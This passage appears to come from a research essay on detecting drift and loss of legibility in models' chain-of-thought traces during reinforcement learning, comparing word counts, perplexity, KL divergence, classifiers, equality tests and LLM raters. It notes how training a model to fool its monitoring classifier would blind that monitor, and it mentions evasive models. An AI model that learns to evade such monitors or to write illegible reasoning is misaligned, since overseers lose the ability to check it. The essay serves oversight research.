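Word counts are the easiest check to run and probably the best one for clipped writing. Suppose articles make up 6% of the words in an average trace, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points between traces. With 5,000 traces from each checkpoint, a fall from 6% to 5.8% would be nearly seven standard errors. Counting immediately repeated words is just as easy and would catch the o3 phrase "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", quoted in a comment on *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought*.

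Word counts also fall when a trace contains more notation. A trace with more equations has fewer articles per 100 tokens even if its sentences are complete, so the count should cover only sentences.

Counting characters by script can reveal language switching with very little compute. At the rates Apollo Research found, 5,000 traces of 1,000 tokens each would contain about 800 tokens in a non-Latin script for GPT-5 and about 27,500 for GPT-5.3-Codex, a difference that can be seen without an encoder. Language identification software could extend the check to languages written in the Latin alphabet, though it is unreliable on fragments of a word or two.

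#### Perplexity and direct divergence

An overseer can also measure each checkpoint's traces by their perplexity, which is how poorly the model from before reinforcement learning predicts them. When Liu and colleagues tested damaged prose, perplexity under GPT-2 moved by 47 null standard deviations when words were out of order and 62 when sentences were repeated. It moved by only 1.1 for contradictions and 0.8 for reversed causes, about the same as for a harmless paraphrase (1.4).

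Perplexity under the starting model can fall during reinforcement learning even as the model drifts, because this training tends to make models more certain. For example, the first traces might have an average surprise of 0.8 per token under both the starting model and the current one, which are still identical. Later traces might have a surprise of 0.5 under the starting model and 0.3 under the current one. Perplexity under the starting model would then have fallen from 2.2 to 1.6, as if the text had become more normal. But the KL divergence from the starting model, which is the difference between the two surprises, would have risen from 0 to 0.2 per token.

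Anyone with the weights of both checkpoints can compute the KL divergence between them without an encoder or clusters. For a model's developer, it seems a better measure of total change than any of the embedding distances. But it doesn't indicate the direction of the change, so a model that corrects an arithmetic habit might have the same KL divergence as one that invents a private vocabulary.

#### Trained classifiers

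A classifier learns which differences separate two collections, so the relevant differences don't have to lie along the encoder's main directions. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) trains one alongside a model during reinforcement learning to distinguish the model's outputs from human demonstrations. The paper warns that such a classifier can rely on any statistical difference, including wordiness, word choice or formatting. To avoid this, the method can first reduce each output to the features that matter, such as the shape of an edit in bug fixing.

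Monitoring has the same problem, because a classifier that separates typed traces from spoken transcripts with 100% accuracy on the first day can't register later drift. Training it to separate each checkpoint's traces from the starting checkpoint's avoids that ceiling, at least early on, and the traces it classifies most confidently are the ones to read first. *Right in the Right Way* also rewards the model for fooling its classifier. An overseer should keep a monitoring classifier out of the reward, because training the model to fool it would make its results less informative.

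#### Tests for a changed model

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, wanted to find out whether companies that sell access to Llama models were really serving the published versions. They collected completions of the same prompts from the original model and from the service, and compared them by MMD. Their kernel uses no embeddings:

$$k(y,y')=\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}\{y_i=y'_i\}$$

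The kernel used to compute the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) counts the positions at which two completions of the same prompt have the same token. Repeatedly drawing two samples from the original model and comparing them showed how large the MMD gets by chance.

With 25 prompts and about 10 completions of each, the test caught a typical alteration about three times in four (median power 77.4%). The alterations included watermarks and lower numerical precision. The test also caught fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the fine-tuning used code and the test used Wikipedia. Eleven of 31 commercial services failed the test.

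That is impressive for 250 completions, far fewer than MAUVE needs, but the completions were at most 50 tokens long. In longer traces, one extra word shifts every later token out of position, and the kernel then counts mostly accidental matches. Applying the kernel to only the first 50 tokens might still work well, because Meng and colleagues found the largest changes near the beginning.

A more basic limitation is that the test only detects whether the model has changed at all. Reinforcement learning certainly changes it, so after the first few checkpoints the result will nearly always be positive. Gao and colleagues also use the MMD to estimate how far apart two models are, which would be more useful here. *AgentProv* (2026) adapts the kernel to count two samples as similar only if they come from the same prompt template and choose the same option, which makes the squared MMD a squared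 distance between histograms. With cluster numbers in place of options, this distance would compare the kinds of trace each model writes for each problem.

*DiFR* (2025) summarises another test, which ranks one completion from the model under test among about 100 from the reference model, by the probability the reference model assigns to each. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. The test needs the reference model's probabilities, which a developer has for its own checkpoints.

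#### Asking a model to rate the traces

The most direct way to check legibility is to rate it. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, wrote a prompt that any capable language model can use to rate a trace's legibility and its coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output). Several leading models scored high, and the researchers confirmed that ratings fell when they damaged traces on purpose. They offer the prompt to developers for tracking the effects of design decisions.

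Coverage is especially useful because none of the distances can detect a missing step. However, the rater is itself a language model and may follow odd text that a person can't. Emmons and colleagues also say that the ratings don't replace tests against a deliberately evasive model.

### Harmless reasons for a larger distance

Longer traces are the most likely cause of a false alarm. Suppose that 60% of a model's traces are short and 40% are long at the start of training, and that 40% are short and 60% are long at the end, but neither kind reads any differently. If the clusters separate short traces from long ones, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.020, which is higher than if 5% of the traces had turned into gibberish. Drawing equal numbers of short and long traces from each checkpoint brings the divergence back to zero.

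Changes in notation can also affect the distance. If a model starts writing $3x+2=11$ instead of "three times the number plus two is eleven", its text moves away from its earlier text and perhaps toward that of human mathematicians. Replacing every equation with the same placeholder and scoring the traces again would show how much of the distance comes from the equations. The difference between the two scores is still worth examining, because it can include drift in the reasoning itself, such as reversed subtractions.

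The problem set is kept fixed across checkpoints because harder problems at one checkpoint would raise the distance. Difficulty can still affect the distance when the problems are fixed, since an early checkpoint may stop after a few lines on a hard problem while a later one works through it. The later collection then contains more text about hard mathematics. Scoring only the problems that both checkpoints solved removes most of this effect, but it also removes the hard problems on which Sullivan and Koller expect the most drift. It seems best to report scores for both the full set and the solved subset.

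Some real changes in reasoning text are improvements. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) added rewards for the quality of the reasoning itself and compared the resulting traces with those from supervised fine-tuning. The new traces had more concrete steps and more explicit calculations, but less varied wording. A distance might show only that the text had changed, even though the traces had become easier to check.

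### Does distance track legibility?

Nobody seems to have measured embedding distance and legibility on the same reasoning traces. Two studies of legibility suggest that the connection is weak.

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* found that longer traces tended to be more useful in helping small models finish a problem, with a correlation of 0.68 between length and usefulness. Gemma-3-12B averaged 686 tokens per trace, fairly close to the length of a long human solution, and ranked seventh of the 12 models for usefulness. NVIDIA's OpenReasoning model averaged 5,716 tokens, far more than people write, and ranked second. Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked first and had the second most repetitive traces.

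Embedding distances detect length and repetition especially well, so ranking these models by their distance from human solutions would probably put them in close to the wrong order. The study's own ranking may partly reflect length, because the small models read a percentage of each trace, and 20% of a long trace contains more text than 20% of a short one. But the length-adjusted ranking still correlated at 0.73 with the original.

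Usefulness to a small model did matter for oversight, at least in mathematics. After errors were planted in traces, Phi-3-Mini, one of the small models, judged whether each trace was correct. The more useful a model's traces had been, the more often Phi-3-Mini was right when it judged one incorrect, with a correlation of 0.90. On graduate-level science questions the correlation was 0.77, but it disappeared after adjusting for length. Phi-3-Mini probably didn't know enough science to judge those traces, however clearly they were written.

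In an experiment by Levy and colleagues, human readers chose which earlier sentence in a reasoning trace a later one depended on, and did barely better than chance overall. Their accuracy was 37.8% on traces from DeepSeek-R1, but only 20.9% on traces from Qwen3-32B, which is below the 25% expected from guessing. Both models were solving easy school problems in fluent English. Even when at least half of the readers chose the same sentence, that choice was right only 40% of the time.

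This standard is stricter than ordinary legibility, but it shows that two models can differ widely in how much they mislead readers even when neither writes anything strange. A low distance between their texts therefore doesn't rule out such a difference.

A direct test would score the same checkpoints for distance and legibility. However, two quantities that each rise or fall steadily during training will correlate almost perfectly even if they are unrelated. It would be more convincing to compare the changes from one checkpoint to the next, or to compare several runs at the same stage. If distance tracks legibility, the runs in which distance rose fastest should have the traces that readers find hardest to follow.
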